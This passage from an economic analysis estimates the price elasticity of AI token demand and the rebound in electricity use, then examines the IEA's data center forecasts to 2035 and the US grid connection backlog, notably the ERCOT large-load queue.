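Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, even though tokens had become over 90% cheaper since 2023, and quoted the economist Torsten Slok, who called this the Jevons paradox in action. The doubling came from an index compiled by the data company Silicon Data, which, according to the trading firm Citadel Securities, measures the price and mix of the tokens people buy. If it doubled, people were paying more for the average token, but not necessarily spending more in total. The increase is therefore not evidence about how people respond to lower prices.

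### Comparing models, and comparing hosts of the same model

The lowest estimate, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07, comes from OpenRouter's own records. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed over 100 trillion tokens and plotted each model's use against the price customers paid after caching discounts. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use.

This comparison is weak evidence of how use changes when a price falls, because cheap and expensive models also differ in quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash but was used about one and a half times as much. Qwen 2 7B, a small, older model, cost about a third as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and had less than a thousandth of its use.

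Aubakirova and colleagues see some signs of the Jevons paradox in cheap, capable models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. As these models got cheaper, developers built them into more products, wrote longer prompts and ran more attempts at each task. The study does not test whether the lower prices caused this. It also predicts that demand will become more elastic as competing models become more alike.

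Demirer and colleagues removed much of the quality problem by comparing companies that host the same model. Anyone with enough GPUs can run an open-source model, so many hosts sell the same model at different prices. The researchers used 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter to estimate how a host's token volume changes with its price, controlling for the host's speed, its delay before answering and the longest prompt it accepts.

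Without controlling for which model a host offers, the estimated price elasticity of use is 0.55. Comparing only hosts of the same model raises it to 1.08. The strictest estimate, which also controls for each host's usual level of use and daily changes in each model's popularity, is 1.11. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the true elasticity may be below 1.

The estimate of 1.11 also includes customers who switch between hosts of the same model. When one host cuts its price, some of its new customers come from these other hosts, which does not change total use. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so customers do not decide part of the response. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity of the whole market is smaller than 1.11 and that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to operate in the short run. A 2026 version by Demirer,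 Fradkin and Tadelis in the Journal of Economic Perspectives uses only the OpenRouter data, and elasticity does not appear in its abstract.

The 2025 paper acknowledges that the conclusion may not hold over longer periods. A company may take months to decide whether to use AI for a task, so it will hardly react to a price change this week but may react strongly to several years of falling prices. In Small and Van Dender's study of driving, the long-run rebound was about five times the short-run one.

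### The GPT-5.6 price cuts

A large price cut in the summer of 2026 gives a more direct test. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions, Luna, Terra and Sol, from cheapest to most expensive. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that three weeks after launch, OpenAI cut Luna's price by about 80% and Terra's by 20%. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes what happened when its customers got a further 50% off both models from July 27 to August 14. Sol stayed at full price.

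| Model | Price during the discount | Daily tokens | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | −90% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
| Terra | −60% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 |
| Sol | no change | 1.11 times | 1.11 times | none |

The last two columns are calculated from OpenRouter's figures. For changes this large, the elasticity is the logarithm of the factor by which use grew divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the price fell. Luna's elasticity is ln(13.8) ÷ ln(10), or 1.1. The calculation leaves out the first three days, when the discount was only 50%.

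Much of the increase could have come from users switching models. The two discounted models, Luna and Terra, went from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on OpenRouter, and OpenRouter attributes about three quarters of this gain to share lost by other companies' models. But shares add up to 100%, so other models' shares would have fallen even if every extra token were new use. OpenAI's volume nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, which implies that total use of OpenRouter grew by up to 15%. The extra Luna and Terra tokens came to about 8% of the earlier total, so they could all have been new use, but they could also have replaced tokens that other models would have processed.

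Such a short comparison is unreliable, as the following days showed. When the discount ended, the price of both models on OpenRouter doubled, because only OpenAI's own cuts remained. Over the next six days, daily use of the two was 38% higher than during the discount, mostly because of a few very large customers, according to OpenRouter. The same formula applied to those days would give a negative elasticity, as if customers bought more because the price rose. Use of these new models was evidently growing for other reasons too, which probably inflates the estimates of 1.1 and 1.9, although Sol launched on the same day and grew by only 11% during the discount.

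### Why growth in use overstates elasticity

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software, tracks what American businesses pay for AI. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the effective price per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Token volume was growing, but Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, warned that it might not grow enough to make up for the lower price. Among the 1% of firms that spend the most, median monthly spending per employee fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205.

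If spending kept falling along with prices, that would suggest an elasticity below 1. One month of data is too little to establish a trend, since many engineers take August off and Ramp often revises its latest figures. Earlier in the summer, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* found that total spending was rising faster than firms' willingness to switch to cheaper options.

Ramp's data over a longer period seem to give the opposite result. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, quotes them as showing 11.1 times as many tokens for 4.7 times the spending. He puts the fall in price at 43% and the elasticity at 4.3. But if spending rose 4.7-fold and volume 11.1-fold, the average price fell to 42% of its earlier level, a fall of 58%. With that correction, the elasticity is:

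ln(11.1) ÷ ln(11.1 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.8

The same correction lowers his figure for OpenRouter from 6.8 to 4.5.

Even 2.8 is too high, because the formula credits the lower price with all of the growth in use. Over the same period, models improved, AI agents spread and more firms started using AI. Suppose that these changes alone would have multiplied use by D if prices had stayed the same. The price fell by a factor of 2.36, so:

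11.1 = D × 2.36^η

| Growth in use if prices had not changed (D) | Elasticity (η) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 |
| 2 times | 2.0 |
| 3 times | 1.5 |
| 4.7 times | 1.0 |
| 8 times | 0.4 |

At an elasticity of 1, a price cut leaves spending unchanged, so any growth in spending must have another cause. The elasticity is therefore 1 when D, the growth in use that would have happened without cheaper tokens, equals the growth in spending. Spending in Ramp's data grew 4.7-fold, so the elasticity is above 1 only if D is less than 4.7.

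Demand can grow that much without a large price cut. YipitData reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, while average token prices across the market fell by only 6%. If Anthropic's prices moved with the market, its customers bought about 5.6 times as many tokens. The simple formula would then give an elasticity of 28, which implausibly implies that a 1% price cut raises use by 28%. Anthropic took some of this growth from rivals, but much of it must have come from better models and new customers.

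Anthropic's Opus 4.5 poses the same problem. YipitData says that Anthropic cut the price by 67% with this model in late 2025. Tunguz notes that the company's quarterly sales growth then rose from 48% to 132%, and he infers an elasticity well above 1. But Opus 4.5 was also more capable than its predecessor, which gave customers a second reason to buy more.

### Cheaper tokens without a price cut

The average price per token can fall even when no seller changes its prices. In April 2026, Ramp found that businesses paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.40 for Claude Haiku 4.5. At those prices, a firm that used only Opus and moved half its tokens to Haiku would have lowered its average price by 30%.

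*The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Kharazian's view that Ramp's average fell in 2026 both because AI companies cut prices and because customers switched to simpler models. The most advanced models' share of tokens fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September, and some companies now give employees a cheaper model by default.

When users switch between models, estimates of demand elasticity can be biased in either direction. In data on a single model, switching makes demand look too elastic, because tokens that users moved from a rival model count as a response to the lower price. In data on all models, it can make demand look less elastic than it is, because switching to a cheaper model lowers the average price but may leave the number of tokens unchanged.

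Caching is more likely to exaggerate the elasticity. Suppose an application sends a 100,000-token document to a model once, at full price. An agent then does a similar job in ten steps and sends the document at every step. The first copy is billed at full price and the other nine at a tenth of that price. If we ignore the model's answers, the agent uses ten times as many tokens and costs 1.9 times as much, so its average price per token is 81% lower. The simple formula would give an elasticity of 1.4 even though no prices changed.

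### From tokens to electricity

An elasticity for tokens applies to electricity use only if the electricity used per token falls along with the price, and it may not. OpenAI says that improvements to low-level software cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20%, and that other experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together these would lower the cost by about 30%, much less than the 80% cut in Luna's price. OpenAI may have found other savings, but it may also have accepted a lower profit margin, since Axios notes that cheap Chinese models were putting pressure on the company.

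The effect on energy use depends heavily on how much of a price cut comes from greater efficiency. With an elasticity of 1.1, an 80% price cut raises token use 5.9-fold. If electricity per token also falls by 80%, total electricity use rises by 17%. If electricity per token falls by only 30%, total electricity use rises about fourfold. Lower margins, not greater efficiency, would cause most of that fourfold increase, so most of it would not be a rebound.

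DeepSeek's R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI was charging $15 for its reasoning model o1. Du takes this as evidence that o1's price reflected market power more than cost. Efficiency may explain part of the gap, because R1 has the same mixture-of-experts design as V3.

Switching to a smaller model reduces the electricity used per answer. In the IEA's figures for short text answers, a medium-sized model used about a sixth as much GPU electricity as a large one. A customer who switched from the large model to the medium-sized one and requested three times as many answers would therefore use half as much GPU electricity. Cached tokens also need less computation than new ones. Token counts can therefore rise much faster than electricity use. The 13.8-fold rise in Luna's tokens may even have lowered electricity use if most of them replaced tokens from larger models.

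GPU rents provide some evidence that does not depend on counting tokens. Tunguz reports that rents at specialized cloud companies rose 48% in a year while token prices were falling. If demand had been inelastic and nothing else had changed, efficiency gains would have left some chips idle and lowered rents. Demand for computing grew faster than supply, but better models could have caused this as easily as cheaper tokens.

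### A plausible range

| Estimate | What it compares | Elasticity | Likely error for AI use as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | 0.05–0.07 | Too low, because better models cost more |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same model | 1.1 | Too high for the short run, because customers switch hosts |
| GPT-5.6 discounts | The same models before and during the discount | 1.1 and 1.9 | Too high, because customers switch models and use was already growing |
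| Ramp data, corrected | All tokens over time | 2.8 | Too high, because better models also raised demand |

None of these estimates measures how total AI use responds over several years to a lower price for the same quality. An elasticity between about 0.5 and 1 is reasonable for the short run. The upper end follows from Demirer and colleagues' argument that demand across the whole market responds less to price than demand at a single host. The lower end is a judgment, because the only estimates below 0.5 compare models of very different quality.

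Over several years, the elasticity could be from about 0.7 to 2. An elasticity of 2 would mean that better models, agents and new customers had only doubled use in Ramp's data, which seems low. It would also exceed the peak of about 1.7 that Fouquet and Pearson found for Victorian lighting. An elasticity below 1 is possible because so much of the recent growth had causes other than falling prices. OpenRouter's customers are also probably more sensitive to price than most. YipitData found that large companies were moving toward expensive models in early 2026, while developers on OpenRouter were looking for cheaper ones.

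These ranges imply that a small efficiency gain that cuts all costs equally would have a rebound of 50–100% in the short run and 70–200% over several years. If better software halved all costs, total electricity use could eventually be anywhere from 19% lower to twice as high as it would have been without the gain. The rebound is smaller for a gain that saves only electricity, such as better cooling. If electricity is 7% of costs, as in the earlier example of an AI data center, even an elasticity of 2 gives a rebound of 14%.

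## The International Energy Agency's forecasts to 2035

The world's data centers used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and the IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* reports that world electricity use was 28,600 TWh in 2025. Data centers therefore used about 1.7% of the total, and the agency expects their share to reach around 3% in 2030. The United States and China account for almost four fifths of the increase.

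In this forecast, AI-focused data centers more than triple their electricity use, to about 465 TWh. This implies that they used roughly 150 TWh in 2025 and account for about two thirds of the expected growth. The rest would come from all other data centers, whose use would rise from about 335 TWh to 480 TWh.

The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030. That is growth of about 25% a year, half the 50% recorded in 2025. If growth continued at 50% a year, these sites would use over 1,100 TWh in 2030, more than the IEA expects for all data centers. The forecast therefore depends on growth slowing sharply, which the agency attributes mainly to a shortage of chips, grid connections and power equipment.

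These totals are close to those in the agency's first report on AI and energy, from April 2025. The agency also includes its data center forecast in the main scenarios of the World Energy Outlook, its annual study of the whole energy system. Evans (2026) reports in Carbon Brief that those scenarios changed little in the November 2026 edition, despite that year's crisis in oil and gas supplies. This is only weak evidence that the data center forecast also stayed the same, because data centers use too little of the world's energy to affect the scenarios much.

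### From server shipments to electricity

The IEA counts equipment, much as Masanet's team did for the 2010s, using a method that Berkeley Lab developed over two decades. From market research firms' records and forecasts of server shipments, it works out how many servers of each kind are running in a given year. The average power of each server is:

average power = idle power + utilization × (maximum power − idle power)

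The agency then adds storage and network equipment and multiplies the result by PUE. It does this separately for three kinds of data center: those that companies run for themselves, those that rent out space or computing, and the very large "hyperscale" sites of companies such as Google.

In 2025 the computers used 352 TWh, and an average PUE of 1.38 brings the total to 485 TWh. In the 2030 forecast the computers use 732 TWh and the average PUE falls to 1.29, for a total of 945 TWh. If the PUE stayed at 1.38, the 2030 total would be about 1,010 TWh. More efficient buildings therefore save about 65 TWh in 2030, while the computers' annual use grows by 380 TWh from 2025.

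The most important input is the number of AI chips. The IEA expects annual shipments to grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, in line with industry projections. By 2030, companies would be adding around 20 GW of AI servers every year.

Chip shipments are easier to forecast than the number of questions people will ask an AI system, because few companies make advanced chips and their customers order them well ahead. But counting shipments is little help in judging whether efficiency gains raise or lower energy use. If new software halved the computation needed for each task, the calculation would change only if companies then bought a different number of servers or kept them busier. Companies also order chips based on the demand they expect, which depends partly on how cheap AI becomes. The shipment forecasts therefore already include some rebound, which can't be separated out.

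Shipment forecasts also run only about five years ahead. The IEA calls its figures for 2035 exploratory.

### Four cases

| Case | Main assumption | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Stronger demand for AI, and shortages of chips and power ease | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| Base | Current trends in demand, investment and supply | 945 | 1,193 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand as the Base Case, with extra efficiency gains | 868 | 1,013 |
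| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment and local delays | 833 | 942 |

Electricity use nearly doubles between 2025 and 2035 even in the lowest case. The cases differ little in 2030. Lift-Off is only 7% above the Base Case that year because the IEA thinks supply shortages rule out much faster growth before then. By 2035 the highest case is 74% above the lowest.

The Base Case is less convincing after 2030. Growth drops from about 14% to under 5% a year, just as the shortages that held it back are supposed to ease. The IEA says use could be higher than expected in those years. Yet Lift-Off is only 37% above the Base Case in 2035, while PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reported a possible difference of up to 45% in the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition also gives a wider range for 2035, 700 to 1,700 TWh, which does not match its table of results.

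Spending plans suggest that the Base Case could be too low even for 2030. The IEA says the Base Case implies $3.9 trillion of investment in data centers from 2026 to 2030, or $780 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Not all of that is for data centers, and the price of the memory that AI chips need rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, so each dollar buys less capacity than it did. Investors could also lose patience, as in the Headwinds Case. But if the four companies kept spending at their 2026 level, they could pay for most of the worldwide data center growth in the Base Case.

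### The saving in the High Efficiency Case

In the High Efficiency Case, the IEA keeps demand for AI and other digital services at the Base Case level but assumes that developers improve their models further, customers stop using large models for small tasks, and some computing moves to phones and other devices. Data centers use 77 TWh less than in the Base Case in 2030 and 180 TWh (15%) less in 2035.

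Keeping demand constant assumes that these extra gains cause no rebound. (The Base Case already includes large efficiency gains and any extra use they cause.) The 180 TWh is therefore the expected saving in the rebound formula, and any rebound would make the actual saving smaller.

| Rebound | Saving in 2030 (TWh) | Saving in 2035 (TWh) | Total use in 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, as in the High Efficiency Case | 77 | 180 | 1,013 |
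| 50% | 39 | 90 | 1,103 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1,193 |
| 150% | −39 | −90 | 1,283 |

In these figures, demand affects electricity use more than efficiency does, whatever the size of the rebound. Stronger demand adds 444 TWh to the Base Case in 2035, and weaker demand subtracts 251 TWh. Even with no rebound, data centers would use more than twice as much electricity in 2035 as in 2025.

The right rebound to assume depends on where the saving comes from. In 2035, data centers that companies run for themselves use 234 TWh in the Base Case but only 37 TWh in the High Efficiency Case. This 197 TWh drop exceeds the total saving because hyperscale sites and those that rent out space or computing use slightly more in the High Efficiency Case, 975 TWh rather than 958 TWh. The High Efficiency Case therefore looks largely like a continuation of the move out of inefficient server rooms that helped keep electricity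 use flat in the 2010s. More efficient AI may also contribute by making room at the large sites for the work that moves there, but the published figures do not separate the two effects.

Half of the 180 TWh is electricity for computers and half is for cooling and other overhead. The rebound should be small for the overhead, but for the work done with fewer servers it could be about as large as the price elasticity of demand. If the long-run elasticity for AI is 0.7 to 2, as estimated above, and electricity is 7% of costs, the combined rebound would be roughly 40–110%.

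The lower part of that range seems more likely here. Much of the software in company server rooms is ordinary business software, and a firm does not need twice as much payroll processing just because it has become cheaper. A rebound of about 50% would leave a saving of 90 TWh in 2035. In the next few years, the rebound could be closer to 100% for any efficiency gain that frees up AI chips, since customers are waiting for them.

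### Chip sales and electricity use

Chip sales offer a check on the 50% growth in AI-focused electricity use. The research group Epoch AI estimates, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Performance per watt in leading chips improves by 30–40% a year, so the electric power that newly sold chips can draw should grow by a factor of:

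2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8 to 2.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.9

That is growth of 80–90% a year, far more than 50%.

Electricity use depends on all the chips in operation, while Epoch AI's figure covers only new ones. Counting the whole stock makes the gap wider. The installed stock grows more slowly than sales when sales suddenly speed up, but sales growth slowed after 2023, which has the opposite effect. If performance per watt improved by 35% a year and chips from before 2022 were negligible, the average power of the installed chips would have grown 2.2-fold in 2025.

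Growth of 50% would fit these sales only if AI-focused sites also had an older, constant load about as large as that of all the AI chips sold from 2022 to 2024. Part of such a load exists, because the sites also contain ordinary servers, storage and network equipment, which the IEA's definition seems to include. Epoch AI's figure also includes chips in data centers that have too few of them to count as AI-focused.

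New chips may also draw less power than they could. Some wait months for a building or a grid connection, and others are idle for much of the day. Berkeley Lab lowered its estimate for 2024 partly because the chips that answer users' requests seemed less busy than it had assumed. But this would have reduced growth only if the share of idle chips rose during 2025.

Computing power can grow 2.5-fold each year while electric power grows by only 50% if the average chip sold delivers 67% more performance per watt than the year before. Google's AI chips have improved by about 60% a year, so a rapid switch to newer designs could close much of the gap.

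The IEA's 50% may also be too low, since it is based on shipments and assumed utilization rather than metered electricity. Google's data centers used 38% more electricity in 2025. If their electricity use for AI had grown by 50% and everything else had stayed level, AI would have made up about three quarters of their use in 2024. That seems high for a company that also runs YouTube and the world's largest search engine, so its AI use probably grew faster than 50%. However, Google may have grown faster than its competitors.

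The available data aren't good enough to show how much of the gap each of these explanations accounts for. Both estimates show AI's electricity use growing quickly despite large gains in efficiency, but they differ more about the years ahead. A 2.2-fold rise in annual chip shipments by 2030 is growth of only 17% a year. For the total computing power sold to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the average chip sold would have to become more than twice as powerful every year. Unless chips improve much faster than they have so far, the IEA's forecast implies that the growth Epoch AI measured will soon slow.

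### A higher forecast for the United States

Berkeley Lab's June 2026 forecast for the United States is much higher than the IEA's. Their figures for 2024 are close, at 192 TWh and 183 TWh respectively. For 2030, Berkeley Lab's central estimate is 649 TWh, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh, while the IEA expects 426 TWh.

If Berkeley Lab is right about the United States and the IEA is right about every other country, the world's data centers will use about 1,170 TWh in 2030. That is well above the total in Lift-Off, the highest of the four cases. Even with the low end of Berkeley Lab's range, the total would be 1,040 TWh.

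The two forecasts are not fully independent, because the IEA takes its assumptions about server lifetimes, power draw and utilization from Berkeley Lab's 2024 study. The disagreement is therefore probably about how many AI servers American companies can install and power. Berkeley Lab extended current trends without modeling a shortage of grid power, while the IEA allowed for shortages of both power and chips. On that reading, 950 TWh is a forecast of what supply will permit, and customers might well buy more if they could. Extra efficiency would then do little to reduce electricity use before 2030, because companies would use any power it freed.

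### Savings and growth outside data centers

AI also changes how much energy factories, buildings and vehicles use. It can save energy by planning delivery routes, adjusting heating to match the weather, and helping steelworks run their blast furnaces with less fuel. The IEA estimated that if applications companies already use spread through whole industries, they would save 13.5 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035. That is around 3,750 TWh, or 3% of the energy that the world's final users consume.

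The individual cases are well documented, but extending their results to an entire industry is a large step. Many buildings and machines lack the sensors and network connections that such tools need. For example, only about 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart meters. Energy companies also told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle. The estimate also leaves out rebound.

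AI can also raise energy use by making economies grow faster. Economists at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimate that AI could make world GDP 1.3–3.8% higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be. The IEA ran these figures through its energy models and found that energy demand would be 0.9–2.6% higher, or 6 to 19 EJ. (Its summary gives 1–4%, which is closer to the range for GDP.)

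Energy demand rises by only about 0.7% for each 1% of extra GDP in these results, mainly because AI adds most to output in office-based services and in rich countries. In rich countries, energy use per person has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s while GDP per person has grown by a quarter. But an AI boom could use much more energy if robots built factories and houses cheaply, because this would add to the most energy-intensive parts of the economy.

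| Effect on world energy use in 2035 | Size (EJ) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in data center electricity since 2025, Base Case | +2.5 | Equipment counts |
| Wider use of existing AI tools | −13.5 | Case studies applied to whole industries |
| Faster economic growth | +6 to +19 | Economic models |

The IEA warns against adding up the rows because the numbers differ so much in scope and reliability, and it leaves the last two effects out of its main scenarios. The first row also counts only electricity, while the others include all fuels, and it covers computing unrelated to AI. A simple sum would range from a net saving of 5 EJ to a net increase of 8 EJ. If industries achieved only half of the possible savings, the total would be a net increase even with the slowest growth.

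Most of these effects come from what AI can do rather than from more efficient computing, and many would occur even if each task took more electricity. They count as indirect rebound only to the extent that companies adopted AI because efficiency gains had made it cheaper.

### AI adoption by sector

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate AI's net effect on energy use in American workplaces in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*. They took published scores for the share of each occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up, averaged them across the workers in each sector, and multiplied each average by the sector's energy use. This gave about 3,500 TWh of electricity, gas, oil and other fuel use that AI could affect.

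To find out whether that energy use would rise or fall, they used this formula, written here in words:

change = adoption × exposed energy × [(1 − saving) × (1 + extra activity) − 1] + energy for new services

The saving is the fall in energy per unit of output, and the extra activity is the growth in output that results from lower costs. If AI cuts the energy needed per delivery by 20%, deliveries must grow by more than 25% for total energy use to rise.

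| Sector | Energy saved per unit of output | Extra activity | Exposed energy (TWh) | Net change at full adoption (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 15% | 12% | 1,230 | −64 |
| Industry | 17% | 58% | 1,320 | +366 |
| Freight and other commercial transport | 20% | 72% | 1,000 | +328 |

The second and third columns follow from the midpoints of the ranges He and colleagues assumed. The last two columns are their published results, converted to TWh. The total is an increase of about 630 TWh, with a 90% range of roughly 150 to 1,200 TWh. Offices save energy because people need only so much heating and floor space, while factories and trucking firms use more because their customers buy more when prices fall.

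The increases in industry and transport depend heavily on how strongly He and colleagues assume customers respond to lower costs. They multiply the extra activity in each sector by a factor representing this response, which they set between 0.3 and 0.7 for commercial buildings and between 1.5 and 2.5 for industry and transport. With the other assumptions at their midpoints, a factor of 1 would cut the increase to about 90 TWh each in industry and transport, and a factor below 0.7 would turn it into a saving. They report that the direction of change in each sector holds in 88–99% of their simulations, but none of these simulations uses a factor below 1.5 for industry or transport.

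They have no direct evidence for these values, because nobody has measured AI's rebound in these sectors. They draw instead on studies of other technologies, including one that puts the long-run rebound in road transport at about 32%. After a 20% efficiency gain, a 32% rebound means only 8% more driving. The 72% in the table corresponds to a rebound of almost 300%. He and colleagues also convert the earlier estimates more cautiously, which roughly halves the total increase to about 320 TWh.

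Demand for freight could still rise a lot. A self-driving truck saves the driver's wages as well as fuel, so the price of shipping could fall much further than it would from better fuel economy alone. Studies of fuel economy are therefore a poor guide to the effect of driverless trucks and may understate it.

The study also assigns energy to jobs crudely. Its main method attributes as much of a steelworks' energy use to an accountant as to a furnace operator. A second method, which gives more weight to people who run machines, hardly changes the figures for industry and transport but cuts the exposed energy in commercial buildings by about 70%.

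He and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on workplace energy use is larger than the energy it uses in data centers. But they compare the effect of full adoption, for which they give no date, with the 176 TWh that American data centers used in 2023. Berkeley Lab's central forecast for those data centers in 2030 is 649 TWh, about the same as the whole workplace effect. The two could therefore be similar in size, though the workplace estimate is much less certain.

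These estimates are all consistent with Koomey and Masanet's view that nobody can know whether AI will raise or lower energy use in the long run. The answer depends on how many steelworks and office buildings adopt tools that few of them have now, and on how much more people will ship when trucks don't need drivers. The forecasts for data centers are less uncertain, at least in direction, since their electricity use rises in all four of the IEA's cases.

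## The shortage of electric power in the United States

The gap between Berkeley Lab's and the IEA's forecasts for American data centers probably depends on how much a power shortage will hold back construction. Lack of power already delays many sites. It is harder to tell whether the shortage limits total AI computing, because chips are scarce too.

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but cannot connect them quickly. Before a large customer can connect, the grid operator simulates how the new demand would change power flows at peak hours. The utility then has to build any upgrades the simulation shows are needed. New power plants go through a similar process, and their median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

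A data center takes one to two years to build, but according to the IEA, connecting it to the grid can take five to ten years in many places. Transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines take around five. Turbine makers worldwide can produce 50–60 GW a year, and American buyers alone ordered about 54 GW in 2025.

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has run into several of these problems. The Information reported that the Texas grid could supply only eight of as many as 20 buildings until new transmission lines were ready. An OpenAI manager said transformers were so scarce that the company had almost considered assembling its own. The site was supposed to reach 1.2 GW by mid-2026, but only 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Late chips or slow construction may also have contributed to the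 shortfall.

### The Texas queue

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, keeps a list of large customers that want to connect. The figures for this list up to January 2026 come from the IEA, and the later ones come from RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) and Walton's *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (2026).

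| Date | Requested power (GW) | Compared with the record peak of 85 GW |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 63 | 0.7 times |
| April 2025 | 130 | 1.5 times |
| January 2026 | over 230 | 2.7 times |
| April 2026 | over 410 | 4.8 times |
| June 2026 | 438 | 5.2 times |

Data centers accounted for almost 90% of the June total, or about 390 GW. At $45,000 per kilowatt, building them all would cost more than $17 trillion, over four times what the IEA expects the world to invest in data centers from 2026 to 2030. There would not be enough chips either. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other equipment.

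The queue is so long partly because joining it has been cheap. A developer can request power at several sites and build at only one, or make a request before finding any customers. Long waits encourage more of these requests, which make the waits longer. Works in Progress reports that developers withdrew 72% of the connection requests they had made since 2000, though this figure seems to cover mainly power plants. The increase to over 410 GW came after one utility, Oncor, submitted a large group of requests.

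Far less has been built. By March 2026, ERCOT had approved about 9 GW of large loads to switch on and had observed 3.9 GW operating, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's slides. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that Texas added only about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025, so even the smaller requests would strain the grid if many were real.

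The speculative requests also make planning harder. Under ERCOT's recent forecasts, Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production within six years, but ERCOT says the forecasts are wrong because there are so many data center requests, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). Other customers may have to pay for unused lines and plants if utilities build for demand that never appears, but the real projects will wait longer if utilities build too little.

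Texas has tried to identify the serious requests. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) describes rules, made final in June, for assessing large requests in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections until the state had audited the projects. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm BNEF that the order could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion. That demand is about a ninth of the queue.

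ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). In November, Texas environmental regulators resumed reviewing data center permits (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). Those permits are separate from grid connections.

### Generating power on site

Some developers plan to generate their own power, usually with natural gas, either permanently or until a grid connection is ready. The IEA estimates that a data center relying entirely on its own gas turbines needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, because turbines break down and need maintenance.

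A data center that generates its own power needs spare turbines because some will be out of service at times. Suppose a 1 GW data center runs on 50 MW gas turbines, each available 95% of the time, independently of the others. Twenty turbines would be just enough, but all twenty would be available only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). With 26 turbines (1.3 GW), fewer than 20 would be available for only about two hours a year. If each turbine were available just 85% of the time, the site would need 33 of them (1.65 GW) to be at least as reliable. Even then, a fault in the gas pipeline could stop all the turbines at once.

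These spare turbines make the electricity expensive. The IEA estimates that it costs $180–220 per megawatt-hour with the less reliable turbines, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power.

Developers of on-site plants face the same wait for turbines as other buyers. The IEA used satellite images to track 50 GW of planned plants and found that work had not started on 75% of that capacity by February 2026. Only about 5% was complete, the same as a year earlier. The agency expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas plants worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. They could cover 6–13% of the growth in data center capacity there, so most new data centers will still need the grid.

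Batteries can cover sudden jumps in demand, but they usually run down within a few hours, so they cannot replace a missing power supply for long. Demand can jump because AI chips often start and stop work together. In one group of training machines, it rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A gas turbine started at that moment would take around five minutes to reach full output.

### Connections with interruptions at peak times

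Grid operators can connect a data center sooner if it agrees to use less power when demand is highest. Grids are built for peaks that last only a few hours a year, so they have spare capacity at most other times. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that US data centers could free up 76 GW of grid capacity by cutting their annual energy use by 0.25%, if they made the cuts at peak times.

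That 0.25% equals about 22 hours a year at full power. In the earlier example of an AI data center, the machines cost $9,000 a year per kilowatt, or about $1 an hour. Switching them off for 22 hours would waste about $22 per kilowatt, which is trivial compared with the cost of waiting several years for a connection.

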